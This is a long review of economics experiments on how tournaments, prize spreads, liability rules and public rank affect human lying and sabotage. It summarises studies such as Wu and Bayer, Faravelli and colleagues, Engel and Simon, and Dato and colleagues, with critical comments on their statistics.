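A coach or senior executive may benefit from cheating and push for it, while only the athlete or engineer is punished. Wu and Bayer asked whether holding both liable reduces cheating. In their model, two teams, each with a contestant and a manager, compete for a prize of 90. Both members say whether they want the team to cheat, and the team follows one of their answers, picked at random. The contestants then choose how much effort to make. The teams split the prize in proportion to effort, with a cheating team's effort counting double. The contestant gets two-thirds of the team's share and the manager gets one-third. An audit catches a cheating team 25% of the time.

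Cheating brings the team an extra 15 on average, of which the manager gets 5. If only the contestant pays the fine, the manager always wants to cheat. Under joint liability, he pays a third of the fine, which deters him only if his share costs him more than 5 on average. A fine of 65 is enough because it costs him 5.4, but a fine of 55 costs him only 4.6.

Joint liability has the opposite effect on the contestant's incentives. Once changes in effort are counted, she gains 11.7 from cheating if the other team is clean and 8.3 if it cheats. If she pays the whole fine, she expects to lose 13.8 or 16.3, so she stays clean. With joint liability she expects to lose 9.2 or 10.8, and may cheat if she thinks the other team won't. The theory therefore predicts that joint liability reduces cheating if the expected fine exceeds the team's gain of 15. At a 25% detection rate, that means a fine above 60,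 or two-thirds of the prize. With a smaller fine, joint liability can make cheating worthwhile for the contestant without deterring the manager.

Wu and Bayer tested this with 248 participants at the University of Adelaide, who played for 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. They later added a fine of 40, chosen to make joint liability as likely as possible to backfire.

| Fine | Predicted cheating, contestant liable | Predicted cheating, both liable | Observed cheating, contestant liable | Observed cheating, both liable |
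|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50% | 25% | 61% | 53% |
| 55 | 50% | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| 40 | 50% | 100% | 58% | 63% |

With the fine of 65, joint liability reduced cheating by about 8 percentage points. The reduction appeared only in the second half of the experiment, when the estimated difference was 11 points, and it was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Joint liability made no difference with the fine of 55. With the fine of 40, cheating was higher under joint liability, but the increase was not statistically significant.

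With the two larger fines, managers cheated about 80% of the time when they were not liable. When they were liable, they cheated 56% of the time with the fine of 65 and 62% with the fine of 55. They seem to have responded more to being liable than to the size of the fine. This is unsurprising, because a manager who cheated under joint liability would, on average, lose about four Australian cents a round at the higher fine and gain about four at the lower one. Contestants cheated more under joint liability, as the theory predicts, and at the lower fine this increase offset the fall in managers' cheating.

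Wu and Bayer conclude that policymakers can extend liability without worrying about whether fines are high enough. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that managers respond to liability. Each of the four main conditions had only 14 to 17 groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in cheating. Participants also chose openly between two moves in a game, with a known chance of a fine, and did not have to lie to anyone. They therefore probably had weaker moral reservations about cheating than people do in a die-roll task.

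## Experiments that compare pay by rank with pay per unit

Dutcher and colleagues' model predicts more lying in a tournament than under a comparable piece rate, especially by weak contestants. Most teams that compared the two schemes in real-effort tasks found more lying in the tournament, but the increase varies a lot in size. The teams also disagree about whether dishonest people are more likely to choose tournaments.

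### Mazes and a hidden recording program

In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007) gave students in Barcelona 30 minutes to solve mazes in an online game and write down each one they solved. The instructions allowed only the arrow keys and the second of five difficulty levels. But the game also had a button that solved the maze automatically and another that flagged wrong turns, and nobody checked the students' records. A hidden program took a screenshot at every mouse click, so the researchers could later see who had broken the rules and how many mazes each student had really solved.

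Under the piece rate, 32 students earned €0.30 per maze. Another 33 competed in groups of six, where whoever reported the most mazes earned €1.80 for each and the other five earned nothing for theirs. Everyone also received €3 for attending. (The researchers lost some data from the first session because of a fault in the program.)

Twelve of the 32 students on the piece rate cheated in some way (37.5%), compared with 14 of the 33 in the tournament (42.4%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 29. There was stronger evidence that the tournament increased the amount of cheating. Students claimed an average of 1.3 mazes they had not solved under the piece rate and 2.9 in the tournament, a marginally significant difference on a one-sided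 test (p = 0.07).

Women and men seemed to respond differently. Among women, 29% cheated under the piece rate and 60% in the tournament, while among men the shares were 47% and 28%. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer attribute this difference to skill, because the women in their sample solved about 22 mazes on average and the men 29. They split the students at the median of 27 mazes. Of the weaker students, 4 of 14 cheated under the piece rate and 10 of 17 in the tournament, compared with 8 of 18 and 4 of 16 of the stronger students.

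Once they allowed for skill, the difference between men's and women's responses was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because the estimated difference shrank only from 41–44 percentage points to 31–35, and the estimate became less precise. They also measured skill by how many mazes students solved while able to cheat. A student who planned to lie had less reason to keep solving mazes, so some of the students counted as less skilled may have been capable ones who stopped trying.

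Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that poor performers either felt entitled to cheat, because they had no honest chance of winning, or wanted to avoid embarrassment. Only one cheater won a tournament by cheating, so those who cheated to win, if any did, mostly failed. The researchers doubt that the pattern would hold everywhere. Their contestants varied widely in ability, so the best faced little competition. In professional sport or top management, rivals are often so evenly matched that a little cheating decides who wins.

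Readers of popular accounts can easily miss these details. In *Does greater competition improve performance or increase cheating?*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2010) wrote that students in the tournament "just cheated more". He then explained that the increase came from poorer performers, but a reader who remembers only the first statement will think the experiment found a clear overall rise.

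### Coins, grids and sums

Other experiments used fewer contestants and found clearer effects. In *Sloppy work, lies and theft*, Belot and Schröder (2013) asked people to identify euro coins and report how many they had identified. Some earned a piece rate and some earned fixed pay. Others, according to Dato and colleagues, competed in groups of four for a single €50 prize. Participants could make careless mistakes, exaggerate their output or pocket the coins, though nobody pointed this out to them.

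Belot and Schröder found that people in the contest did more useful work than people under the other two schemes, but also engaged in more harmful behaviour. Dato and colleagues report that lying in particular was more frequent. Across all the schemes, harmful behaviour amounted to 10% of average output. Almost all of it was mistakes and false reports, and there was essentially no theft.

In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) gave 119 students at the University of Queensland the grid task that Necker and Paetzel later adopted. Under the piece rate, students earned one Australian dollar for each grid they reported solving. In the tournament, they competed in pairs, and the one who reported more grids earned $2 for each while the other earned nothing. Every student worked under both schemes, and about half started with the tournament. Students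 put their worksheets in a box that stayed closed until everyone had left, but identity numbers let the researchers match each worksheet to a report afterwards.

The cleanest comparison uses only each student's first grid task. In that task, 36% of students on the piece rate over-reported, compared with 68% in the tournament. The average exaggeration was 1.4 grids under the piece rate and 5.4 in the tournament. Counting isolated one-grid errors as honest mistakes lowers the shares to 29% and 55%.

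With both tasks included, the shares of students who over-reported are closer, at 45% under the piece rate and 63% in the tournament, because many students who started with the tournament kept lying under the piece rate, where 55% of them over-reported. Practice alone does not explain this, since students who did the tournament second lied no more in it than those who did it first.

Only ten of the 20 grids had a solution, and the students knew that some were impossible but not which ones. Dutcher and colleagues suggest that students who had wasted time on impossible grids may have felt that lying was fair. That might well have increased lying overall, but students under both schemes faced the same impossible grids, so it would explain the gap between the schemes only if it had a stronger effect in a tournament.

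Dutcher and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 196 students added sets of five two-digit numbers. In the first round, everyone earned €0.30 per correct answer, and the students learned only after finishing that they would mark their own work. The researchers replaced the students' green pens with black ones for the marking, so that nobody could secretly add answers. The first round therefore gave the researchers a measure of skill that lying could not affect.

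In the second round, 50 students worked for the same piece rate and 50 competed in pairs, where the winner earned €0.50 per reported answer and the loser €0.10. The other 96 chose between the two schemes. The students on the piece rate exaggerated by an average of 0.7 answers and those in the contest by 5.0. Nearly all the extra lying came from students who thought they were worse than others at the task. In the contest, these students exaggerated by 9.6 answers, compared with 0.9 for the more confident students. Under the piece rate, confidence made no significant difference.

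This is better evidence than the maze experiment provides that pay by rank tempts weak performers in particular to cheat. The researchers asked about confidence only at the end, so some students might have overstated their rivals' ability to excuse their own lies. But students' views of their relative ability closely matched their true scores.

| Experiment | Tournament pay | Piece rate | Average solved, piece rate / tournament | Average exaggeration, piece rate / tournament |
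|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwieren and Weichselbaumer | Best of six: €1.80 per maze; others: nothing | €0.30 | 26.1 / 25.2 | 1.3 / 2.9 |
| Faravelli and colleagues, first task | Better of two: $2 per grid; other: nothing | $1 | 4.2 / 2.7 | 1.4 / 5.4 |
| Dutcher and colleagues, second round | Better of two: €0.50 per answer; other: €0.10 | €0.30 | 21.3 / 19.2 | 0.7 / 5.0 |

The published averages and standard deviations imply a Cohen's d of about 0.4 for exaggeration in the maze experiment and about 0.7 in the first grid task. The maze experiment may therefore have missed a real effect because it had too few participants.

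Employers use tournaments to make people work harder, but of these four experiments, only Belot and Schröder's found this effect. Students in Dutcher and colleagues' contest solved fewer sums than those on the piece rate, but they had also been slower in the first round, and both groups improved by about the same amount. In Faravelli and colleagues' first grid task, students solved over a third fewer grids in the tournament. The drop was especially large among students who never lied under either scheme. They solved 4.3 grids on the piece rate and 2.0 in the tournament. The researchers think the prospect of competing against liars discouraged these students, who received no feedback between tasks and so could only have guessed that their rivals were lying.

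### Lying about oneself and marking down a rival

Rigdon and D'Esterre (2015), in *The effects of competition on the nature of cheating behavior*, compared lying about one's own score with sabotaging a rival's. According to Faravelli and colleagues, the experiment used the grid task with a piece rate, a tournament in which people marked their own work, and a tournament in which they marked their opponent's. People were much more willing to inflate their own results than to mark down someone else's. If only rank matters, adding a point to one's own score helps as much as taking one from the rival, so the difference suggests that many people who will cheat to win are reluctant to harm someone directly.

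That reluctance to sabotage others may be easy to weaken. In *Sabotaging Another* (Rigdon and D'Esterre, 2017), the same researchers exposed people to words such as "trophy" and "dominated" before a winner-take-all contest. The words made people more willing to sabotage a competitor, but not more likely to lie about their own results. Effects of such subtle word cues have often failed to replicate, so this finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

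### Who chooses to compete

Random assignment removes the effect of people choosing their own pay scheme, but outside the laboratory people usually choose whether to enter a competitive profession. If dishonest people are more likely to enter one, it will have more cheating than the pay scheme alone would cause.

Faravelli and colleagues tested this by letting their students choose a scheme for a third grid task. Forty-one students chose the tournament and 78 chose the piece rate. Among students who had lied under both schemes, 40% chose the tournament, compared with 24% of those who had never lied. After allowing for sex, attitude to risk and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that students who had lied earlier were between 9 and 16 percentage points more likely to choose the tournament, depending on the measure of lying. Students who had lied only in the tournament tended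 to avoid it when they had a choice, much as honest students did.

The students' explanations fit this pattern. About a tenth said they planned to be dishonest, and 80% of them chose the tournament. Another tenth or so said they expected others to be dishonest, and none of these students chose the tournament.

When Faravelli and colleagues let students choose how they were paid, 66% of those who chose the tournament lied, compared with 59% of those who chose the piece rate. That difference is not significant, which supports Dato and colleagues' statement that the tournament's effect on cheating disappeared once students could choose. But Faravelli and colleagues' regressions still found larger lies in the tournament, and the difference they say disappeared was in output. Students solved about 4.4 grids in the tournament and 4.3 under the piece rate. The difference in output disappeared mainly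 because a handful of honest students who had chosen to compete worked much harder than when they had no choice.

The gap in lying also narrowed because lying became more common under the piece rate. The share of liars there rose from 45% when students had no choice of scheme to 59% when they did, even though more of the habitual liars had moved to the tournament. In the tournament, the share was 63% without a choice and 66% with one. By the time students could choose, they had all worked under both schemes, and lying may have become easier.

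Dutcher and colleagues found that students who had lied in the first round were no more likely than others to enter the contest when given the choice. About 40% of the students who could choose entered it. Beliefs about other people's lying mattered more, as students were 4.6 percentage points less likely to enter for each extra false answer they expected from others in the contest. Among those who chose the piece rate, the more able students expected particularly heavy lying in the contest, at 4.5 false answers per person, so the contest failed to attract the best performers.

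Neither experiment's result is strong enough to rule out the other's. They measured dishonesty differently, which could explain much of the disagreement. Dutcher and colleagues had few obvious liars to follow, because their students had exaggerated by only 0.6 answers on average in the first round. Faravelli and colleagues had many more, but observed them after some had already competed. The loser in Dutcher and colleagues' contest also kept €0.10 per reported answer, which made the contest less risky.

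*Willingness to Compete in Dirty Competitions* (Buser and Sangi, 2025) examined a related question, whether people will enter a contest when their rival can sabotage them or lie about results. In an online experiment, 300 students in the United States solved number puzzles. Two-thirds of them could choose whether to compete, and the rest served as their opponents. The faster contestant won $8 and the slower got nothing, while anyone who declined to compete received $4 for finishing the puzzles. In some versions, contestants could add 30 seconds to their rival's time, at a cost of $1 if they won. In a later round, students could enter their earlier time in a contest for $2 or take a certain $1, and in some versions contestants could report whatever time they liked.

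| Who can play dirty | Entered when the dirty play was sabotage | Entered when the dirty play was lying |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72% | 58% |
| Only the person choosing | 69% | 70% |
| Both contestants | 64% | 54% |
| Only the rival | 39% | 27% |

People avoided contests in which only the rival could cheat, but they may have done so because they expected to earn less by entering, rather than because they found such contests distasteful. Across the experiment, 30% to 40% of players sabotaged or lied when they could. If 35% of rivals lie and always win, someone who would win half of honest contests expects to earn $0.65 by entering, which is less than the certain $1. When both could cheat, most people were still willing to compete, and many of them competed honestly.

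Sabotage was about as common as lying in Buser and Sangi's experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Rigdon and D'Esterre's finding. A likely reason is that Buser and Sangi offered both as permitted moves, whereas sabotage in Rigdon and D'Esterre's experiment required people to dishonestly mark down an opponent's correct answers. Contestants who expected more dirty play from others were more likely to play dirty, although a programming error prevented them from answering that they expected none.

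Buser and Sangi then asked a representative panel of Dutch adults about dirty competition. People who agreed that almost anything is justified to win, or agreed with similar statements, were more likely to have held a supervisory or management post, even after controlling for general competitiveness. They were also less likely to work in the public sector. Ruthless people may rise faster, or managing others may make people more ruthless, and a survey of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about the choice between a tournament and a piece rate, because the alternative to competing was a fixed sum.

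### The money that a lie earns

In all the comparisons with a piece rate, the tournament also changes how much money people can gain by lying. Suppose a student in the maze experiment has solved 20 mazes, and the best of her five rivals reports 35. Under the piece rate, she earns €0.30 for each false maze she claims. In the tournament, she earns nothing by claiming 14 false mazes, because she still loses. If she claims 16, she wins and earns €64.80, whereas the same lie would add €4.80 to her pay under the piece rate.

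The grid experiment has the same problem. Suppose a student has solved three grids and faces a rival who reports eight, which is about the average report when the tournament came first. Claiming nine would gain the student $6 under the piece rate and $18 in the tournament. Students might therefore lie more in the tournament because the reward is larger, even if they cared nothing about beating anyone.

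Dato and colleagues suggest that these differences in reward help explain why the experiments disagree. With only one winner among six, students in the maze experiment may have thought that cheating was unlikely to make them win. Belot and Schröder's contestants had fewer rivals and a prize of €50. Guesses about rivals matter too, since Dutcher and colleagues found that students in the contest lied more if they expected others to lie more. Their own model shows that equal average rates do not remove the problem. To separate rivalry from money, Dato and colleagues later compared a contest with an individual scheme in which a lie earned the same amount.

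## Experiments that vary the prize, the number of winners and the visibility of rank

Because a tournament differs from a piece rate in several ways, other experimenters have changed one feature at a time, such as the gap between the prizes or whether contestants learn their rank. They find more lying and more sabotage when more money depends on winning. There is less evidence on the effects of changing the number of winners or making rank public.

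### A larger prize spread

*Honesty in tournaments* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2014) turned Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's die-roll task into a two-player tournament and varied the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. People were more honest when the gap was small.

A larger prize spread raises a liar's expected gain and her rival's expected loss by the same amount, so a player who cared equally about both players' money would be no more tempted to lie. Since people did lie more when the spread was larger, at least some of them must have cared less about the rival's loss than about their own gain.

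Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that sabotage increases with the prize spread too. They put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of one employer and three workers, who stayed together for 30 rounds. In the main version, the employer began each round by choosing a total wage bill of 300 or 600 points and one of five prize spreads, including zero. Each worker then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of the other two workers. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker points. The computer added a random number between −60 and 60 to each worker's output, and the worker with the highest total won the larger prize.

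Their model extends Lazear and Rosen's reasoning about effort to sabotage. Because luck covers a range of 120 points, one more unit of either activity raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. Sabotage is the more expensive of the two, to reflect the trouble of hiding it, so for a spread of Δ the model predicts

effort = 7Δ/24 and sabotage = Δ/12.

In the model, when the spread is 120, each worker produces 35 units and destroys 10 units of each rival's output. Each worker loses 20 units to the other two and keeps 15. With a spread of 60, all these figures halve. Sabotage destroys more than half of what the workers produce, but the employer still gains from a larger spread because the remaining output grows.

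Both effort and sabotage rose with the spread, as the model predicts. When employers paid a higher total wage with the same spread, workers worked harder but did not sabotage less. Harbring and Irlenbusch think the workers were returning a favour, and chose to do it through effort, which also improved their own chance of winning. This comparison matters because in the two researchers' earlier experiments a higher winner's prize had also raised the total wage, so either could have caused the extra sabotage.

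One weakness is that the employers chose the spreads themselves. Workers who faced a large spread may have resented the employer, and sabotage could reduce the employer's earnings as well as a rival's. Harbring and Irlenbusch also cite an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman in which employers chose smaller spreads when workers could sabotage each other, and sabotage was again less frequent at low spreads.

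Workers also sabotaged significantly less when the instructions referred to employers, employees, work and "sabotage" than in the main version, where they chose two numbers, A and B. Experiments with neutral wording may therefore overstate how readily people would harm a colleague. Letting all four members exchange messages reduced sabotage as well. The 2011 journal version of *Sabotage in Tournaments* reports that communication can reduce sabotage when the group agrees on equal prizes and higher output.

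### Higher pay without a rival

Larger rewards do not always produce more lying. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, gave 560 people in Rennes a task that involved no competition. In each of 20 rounds, participants saw six closed boxes on a screen, hiding the numbers one to six in random order. They opened the boxes and reported the number in the first one they had clicked on. Higher reports paid more and lying carried no penalty, but the computer recorded every click. After each round, some participants also learned how many of the four others in their group had reported honestly.

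| Pay for reporting a one / a six | Average share lying, no news of others | Average share lying, with news of others | Participants who never lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 / €0.60 | 32.5% | 33.6% | 35.6% |
| €1 / €6 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| €4 / €24 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 48.1% |

Multiplying the pay by ten made almost no difference, while multiplying it by 40 reduced lying by more than ten percentage points. The drop remains statistically significant after accounting for repeated decisions by the same people.

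One possible reason is that honesty also paid well at the top level, where a person who saw a three earned €12 by telling the truth. Le Maux and colleagues doubt this explanation. People lied less after seeing a higher number, but the difference between those who saw a one and those who saw a five was about the same at all three pay levels. The researchers conclude that people responded to how far they were from a six rather than to the money they would earn honestly, and that lying became psychologically harder as the stakes rose. Participants may have worried more about looking dishonest, felt bad about taking so much from the experimenters, or felt grateful for the generous pay. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Le Maux and colleagues also cite Kajackaite and Gneezy, who found that lying increases with pay when people don't have to fear being found out.

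These results are compatible with people lying more when the prize spread is larger. A lie in the box task takes money only from the experimenters, and an honest report always earns something, whereas in a contest an honest player can lose the prize to a dishonest rival. Le Maux and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier experiments) by Gerlach and colleagues, which found that higher pay increases lying in games between players but not in solitary tasks. Still, contests with a top prize 40 times larger than usual might also make some people more honest, and the box task results don't rule that out.

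### Winners, contestants and firms

Cartwright and Menezes report that misreporting peaks at medium levels of competition. A peak is harder to establish than a simple increase because the middle level has to differ from both of the others. Suppose 30% of people misreport under weak competition, 50% under medium competition and 30% under strong competition. Researchers would need about 90 people at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting one of the two differences, and their chance of detecting both would be lower. The peak is plausible but needs replication, so employers should not yet use it to choose the number of prizes.

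In Harbring and Irlenbusch's earlier experiments on sabotage, the number of contestants had almost no effect on behaviour, while a balanced mix of winners' and losers' prizes seemed to encourage productive work. This is a reason to doubt that adding contestants, by itself, makes people behave worse. But sabotage has a visible victim and a cost, so the result may not apply to lying about one's own score.

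One laboratory experiment tested a different kind of pressure, price competition. Participants acted as firms, either as monopolists or in pairs with weak or strong price competition. A computer set some firms' costs, while other firms rolled a die in private and reported their own. Reporting a low cost increased a firm's profit, and nobody could prove that a particular report was false.

Participants lied more in pairs than as monopolists, even though a monopolist stood to gain more money from a lie. Some of the differences were not statistically significant, including the gap between weak and strong competition, which narrowly missed the threshold. Firms in pairs also charged less when they could lie about their costs, even after allowing for the lower costs they claimed.

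This roughly fits Shleifer's argument, since price competition reduced the firms' income and they behaved less honestly. It fits less well with Dewatripont and Tirole's irrelevance result, because the firms could set their own prices. But participants may also have lied to undercut a rival. In one version, monopolists also saw another participant's reported costs, which makes it less likely that the extra lying came simply from watching others.

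### Rank without money

People may cheat for a higher rank even if it earns them no extra money. *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory* (Engel and Simon, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval on competition for status. Participants received a flat wage and learned how their performance ranked against others'. Some then paid to sabotage other people's work or to raise their own recorded performance.

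Since rank did not affect pay, these participants lost money by cheating, which suggests that they valued status. But some people might damage a stranger's work even if they never learned who had come first, so to be sure, researchers would need a comparison group with the same opportunities but no information about rank. According to Engel and Simon, earlier research had not tested sabotage without rank information, so they did.

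The researchers recruited 560 people from a participant pool in Bonn and paid them €5 each to count the ones and zeros in ten small tables. Most participants had an anonymous counterpart doing the same work. Half of these participants received an extra €1 that they could spend on sabotage, and each 1% of it they spent added 1% to their counterpart's recorded time. They decided how much to spend before starting the task. A random draw later determined which member of each pair had their decision carried out, so no one whose decision counted could be sabotaged in return.

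| What participants knew | Bonus for the faster person | Share who sabotaged | Average share of the €1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would never learn the other's time | None | 23% | 7.3% |
| They would learn the other's time | None | 32% | 5.7% |
| They would learn the other's time | €2.50 | 56% | 23.1% |
| As above, but the other's task might be easier or harder | €2.50 | 61% | 22.6% |

The cash bonus had the clearest effect, raising the share of participants who sabotaged by 24 percentage points. Letting participants compare their times raised it by eight points, which could be due to chance. With about 60 people in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for this second effect runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about 24. The experiment therefore shows that money increases sabotage but leaves open how much rank affects it on its own.

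The 23% who sabotaged a counterpart whose time they would never learn are harder to explain. Their relative performance had no consequences, and the sabotage cost them money. Engel and Simon repeated this condition with 56 new participants, who first had to pass a quiz on the rules, and 27% of them chose sabotage. This makes misunderstanding a less likely cause. Engel and Simon suggest that some people wanted to strike first, even though the rules made this pointless, or simply enjoyed being aggressive. Participants may also have wanted to try an option the experimenters had given them.

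If about a quarter of people sabotage a stranger when nothing is at stake, for whatever reason, then some of the sabotage in Charness, Masclet and Villeval's experiment may have had little to do with status.

Sabotage was more understandable when there was a bonus. Among participants who could win one, 57.5% of the saboteurs won it, compared with 40.6% of the others. That higher chance of winning was worth about 42 cents, roughly what the average saboteur set aside for sabotage. On these figures the profit from sabotage was small at best, although Engel and Simon describe it as profitable. Over 40% of the participants competing for the standard bonus sabotaged no one, and Engel and Simon think moral norms probably held them back.

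The possibility of sabotage also made people work faster, by about nine seconds on a task that took roughly two and a half minutes. Earlier experiments, including Charness, Masclet and Villeval's, had found that it discouraged effort. Engel and Simon point out that participants in those experiments knew how they were doing before they could sabotage anyone. Someone who knows she is far behind or far ahead has less reason to keep trying.

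### Public and private scores

Rank may matter more when other people can see it. In *Being Bad to Look Good*, Clark, Keighley and Vasiljevic (2022) ran two online trivia contests, with 1,245 participants in total, to see whether people cheat to look competent. Participants in the public condition chose a username, saw a scoreboard with the top three names in gold, silver and bronze, and expected their own result to appear on it. Participants in the private condition heard nothing about a scoreboard. Both conditions offered a $1 prize, either to the top 20% of individuals or to the best of five teams. The experiments therefore tested the effect of adding publicity to a small cash prize, not the effect of rank alone.

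The first ten questions had no time limit, so participants could look up the answers, although the instructions asked them not to. They had only six seconds for each of the next ten, too little time to search. If publicity raised scores on the first ten questions but not on the next ten, cheating was the likely reason. At the end, participants also said how many answers they had looked up.

In the first study, with 444 participants, publicity had no significant effect on scores or on admitted cheating. In the second, with about 800, people in the public condition scored higher on the untimed questions and admitted to more cheating, but did no better on the timed ones. Across the two studies combined, publicity had a correlation of 0.10 with untimed scores and 0.06 with admitted cheating, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.2 and 0.1.

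Both pooled effects are statistically significant if the analysis assumes that the true effect was the same in the two studies, but neither is if it allows the effect to differ. That second method has little power with only two studies. The data support at most a small effect, which could be close to zero. Publicity also came with a scoreboard, so people may have cheated because they saw how others ranked rather than because others would see their rank. However, the audience consisted of strangers who knew participants only by an invented username, and Clark and colleagues reasonably suggest that people might care more about their standing among coworkers.

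The difference between participants who regularly played in a sports team and those who did not was more consistent than the effect of publicity. The team players did better on the untimed questions in both studies and worse on the timed ones, and they admitted to more cheating. In the second study, publicity affected them more than it affected others. Clark and colleagues had not predicted these differences, and team players may differ from others in many ways. Assigning participants to compete in a team had no clear effect on cheating.

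### The fear of looking like a cheat

Publicity can also discourage cheating if observers might notice it. Le Maux and colleagues cite two comparisons in which people lied less when the experimenter could observe the truth. In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) apply this idea to contests in which the contestants judge each other, as scientists do when they review rivals' grant proposals. A selfish contestant would give herself the top score and everyone else zero, and if every contestant did this, the prize would be awarded by chance.

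In their model, contestants know each other's true quality but see only who wins. Losing is worth 0, and winning is worth

1 − θc.

The prize is worth 1. c is the amount by which others expect the winner to have inflated her own score or marked down her rivals, and θ is how much each point of suspected cheating bothers her. Contestants can always guarantee a win by cheating more, or a loss by cheating less. So if they all have some chance of winning in equilibrium, they must be indifferent between winning and losing, which means that c = 1/θ.

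Suppose the winner loses a quarter of the prize's value for each point of suspected cheating. Each contestant then cheats by four points on average. In one equilibrium, a weak contestant who needs eight extra points to reach a winning total exaggerates half the time and otherwise reports honestly. A better contestant who needs only five points exaggerates 80% of the time and wins more often.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model with 140 participants in Gothenburg, in groups of five. Each person had three minutes to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. They then scored their own answers and those of the other four from 0 to 10. No one else in the group saw these scores. The person with the highest total won 500 kronor (about $50), and the others received 50 kronor each. At the end, the experimenters announced only the winner's identity number.

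Only eight people, or 5.7%, gave themselves a ten and everyone else zero. But participants gave their own answers an average score of 7.1, compared with 4.3 for other people's. Dufwenberg and colleagues treat this gap as cheating, but some participants may have thought their own ideas were better.

The contest still rewarded good work. The person who ranked first in a group on a separate measure of creativity won 38% of the time and the person who ranked second won 30%, compared with 20% each in a lottery. The lowest-ranked person never won, although under the model everyone should have some chance.

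To test whether fear of exposure was responsible, the researchers told half the participants that everyone would later see an objective ranking of the answers, which would make an undeserving winner easier to spot. Two of the 70 people in this half cheated as much as possible, compared with six of 70 in the other half, a difference that chance could easily produce. The published estimates imply that the best person won in six of 14 groups with the ranking and five of 14 without it.

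The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, so its support for the theory is indirect. People who simply dislike lying would also exaggerate less than the rules allow, even if nobody could suspect them. A more direct test would keep the winner's identity secret in some groups and announce it in others.

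## Experiments that separate rivalry from money

A student who lies to win a tournament may want the money, the victory or both. Dato and colleagues separated these motives with an online experiment in which lying raised a participant's chance of getting the larger of two payments by 50 percentage points, whether or not the participant was competing against someone.

### The same lie with and without a rival

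Participants rolled a die at home and reported LOW for a one to four, or HIGH for a five or six. In the contest version, each faced a randomly chosen rival. If one reported HIGH and the other LOW, the one who reported HIGH received £1.20 and the other received £0.20. If both made the same report, a random draw decided who got the £1.20.

Suppose a participant rolls a two. Falsely reporting HIGH raises her chance of winning from 50% to 100% if her rival reports LOW, and from zero to 50% if he reports HIGH. Either way, the lie is worth 50p on average, so her expected gain doesn't depend on how honest she thinks he is.

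The individual version kept these odds but replaced the rival with a random draw, which produced a LOW report 45% of the time and a HIGH report 55% of the time. Dato and colleagues took these figures from a first session of the contest, in which 55 of 100 participants reported HIGH. The bystander version kept the random draw and added a passive participant, who received whichever payment the active one did not. A lie in that version cost somebody else 50p on average, as it did in the contest, but the bystander made no report and could do nothing to win.

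### Guilt, concern for others and the desire to win

In the model behind the experiment, people who roll LOW lie if the gain outweighs their guilt. Let Δu be the value a participant places on getting £1.20 rather than £0.20, and φ the weight she gives to another person's gains relative to her own. Let w be the value of winning beyond the money, which is her desire to win. She lies if her guilt is less than

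- Δu/2 in the individual version,
- (1 − φ)Δu/2 in the bystander version,
- (1 − φ)(Δu + w)/2 in the contest.

The 2 appears in each expression because a lie raises her chance by a half. With a bystander, every penny she gains is one that someone else loses, so her concern for that person reduces the value of the lie. The contest adds w both to what she stands to gain and to what the rival stands to lose, since he would have enjoyed winning too, so φ reduces the whole sum.

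Suppose the extra £1 is worth exactly £1 to her, she values other people's gains a fifth as much as her own, and she would pay 40p for the pleasure of winning. Her thresholds are 50p in the individual version, 40p with a bystander and 56p in the contest. If lying would make her feel as bad as losing 45p, she lies in the individual version and the contest, but tells the truth when lying would leave a bystander worse off.

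If she cared twice as much about others (φ = 0.4), her threshold in the contest would fall to 42p, so she would be honest there but still lie in the individual version. Competition can therefore make some people more honest, even if they enjoy winning. The model predicts less lying in the bystander version than in either the contest or the individual version, but it doesn't predict which of those two will have more.

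### What participants reported

Dato and colleagues recruited people in the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2020 and analysed reports from 803 of them. An honest group would report HIGH a third of the time, and this baseline is needed to estimate the share of liars.

| Version | Who loses if the participant gets £1.20 | Threshold in the example | Reported HIGH | Estimated share of liars |
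|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Nobody | 50p | 53.9% | 31% |
| Bystander | A passive participant | 40p | 49.6% | 24% |
| Contest | A rival who also reports | 56p | 57.4% | 36% |

The share of liars was about 12 percentage points higher in the contest than in the bystander version. Dato and colleagues treat this as a significant effect of the desire to win, but the evidence from 2020 is weak. The p-value was 0.073, which is significant only at the 10% level. They also departed from their preregistered plan by dropping 97 people who twice gave a wrong answer to a question about the rules. These people made up 15% of participants in the individual version, 12% in the bystander version and 6% in the contest, so dropping them may have undone some of the balance from random assignment.

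A second round in 2024 makes the finding more convincing. In the first, contestants had to think about what their rival would report, whereas people in the bystander version saw only a set of odds, and this difference might have explained the result. The researchers therefore matched each new participant's report with one that a real contestant had made earlier. The earlier contestant had no money at stake this time, and a bystander again stood to lose. In this version, 52.6% of people reported HIGH, compared with 61.8% in a new run of the contest (p = 0.040).

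With both rounds combined, about 39% of people lied in the contests and 27% in the bystander versions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 22 percentage points. The 2024 result looks stronger (p = 0.008) among people who understood the rules at the first attempt, but the published counts for this group oddly include all 249 participants in the new bystander version, compared with 74% to 81% in the other versions.

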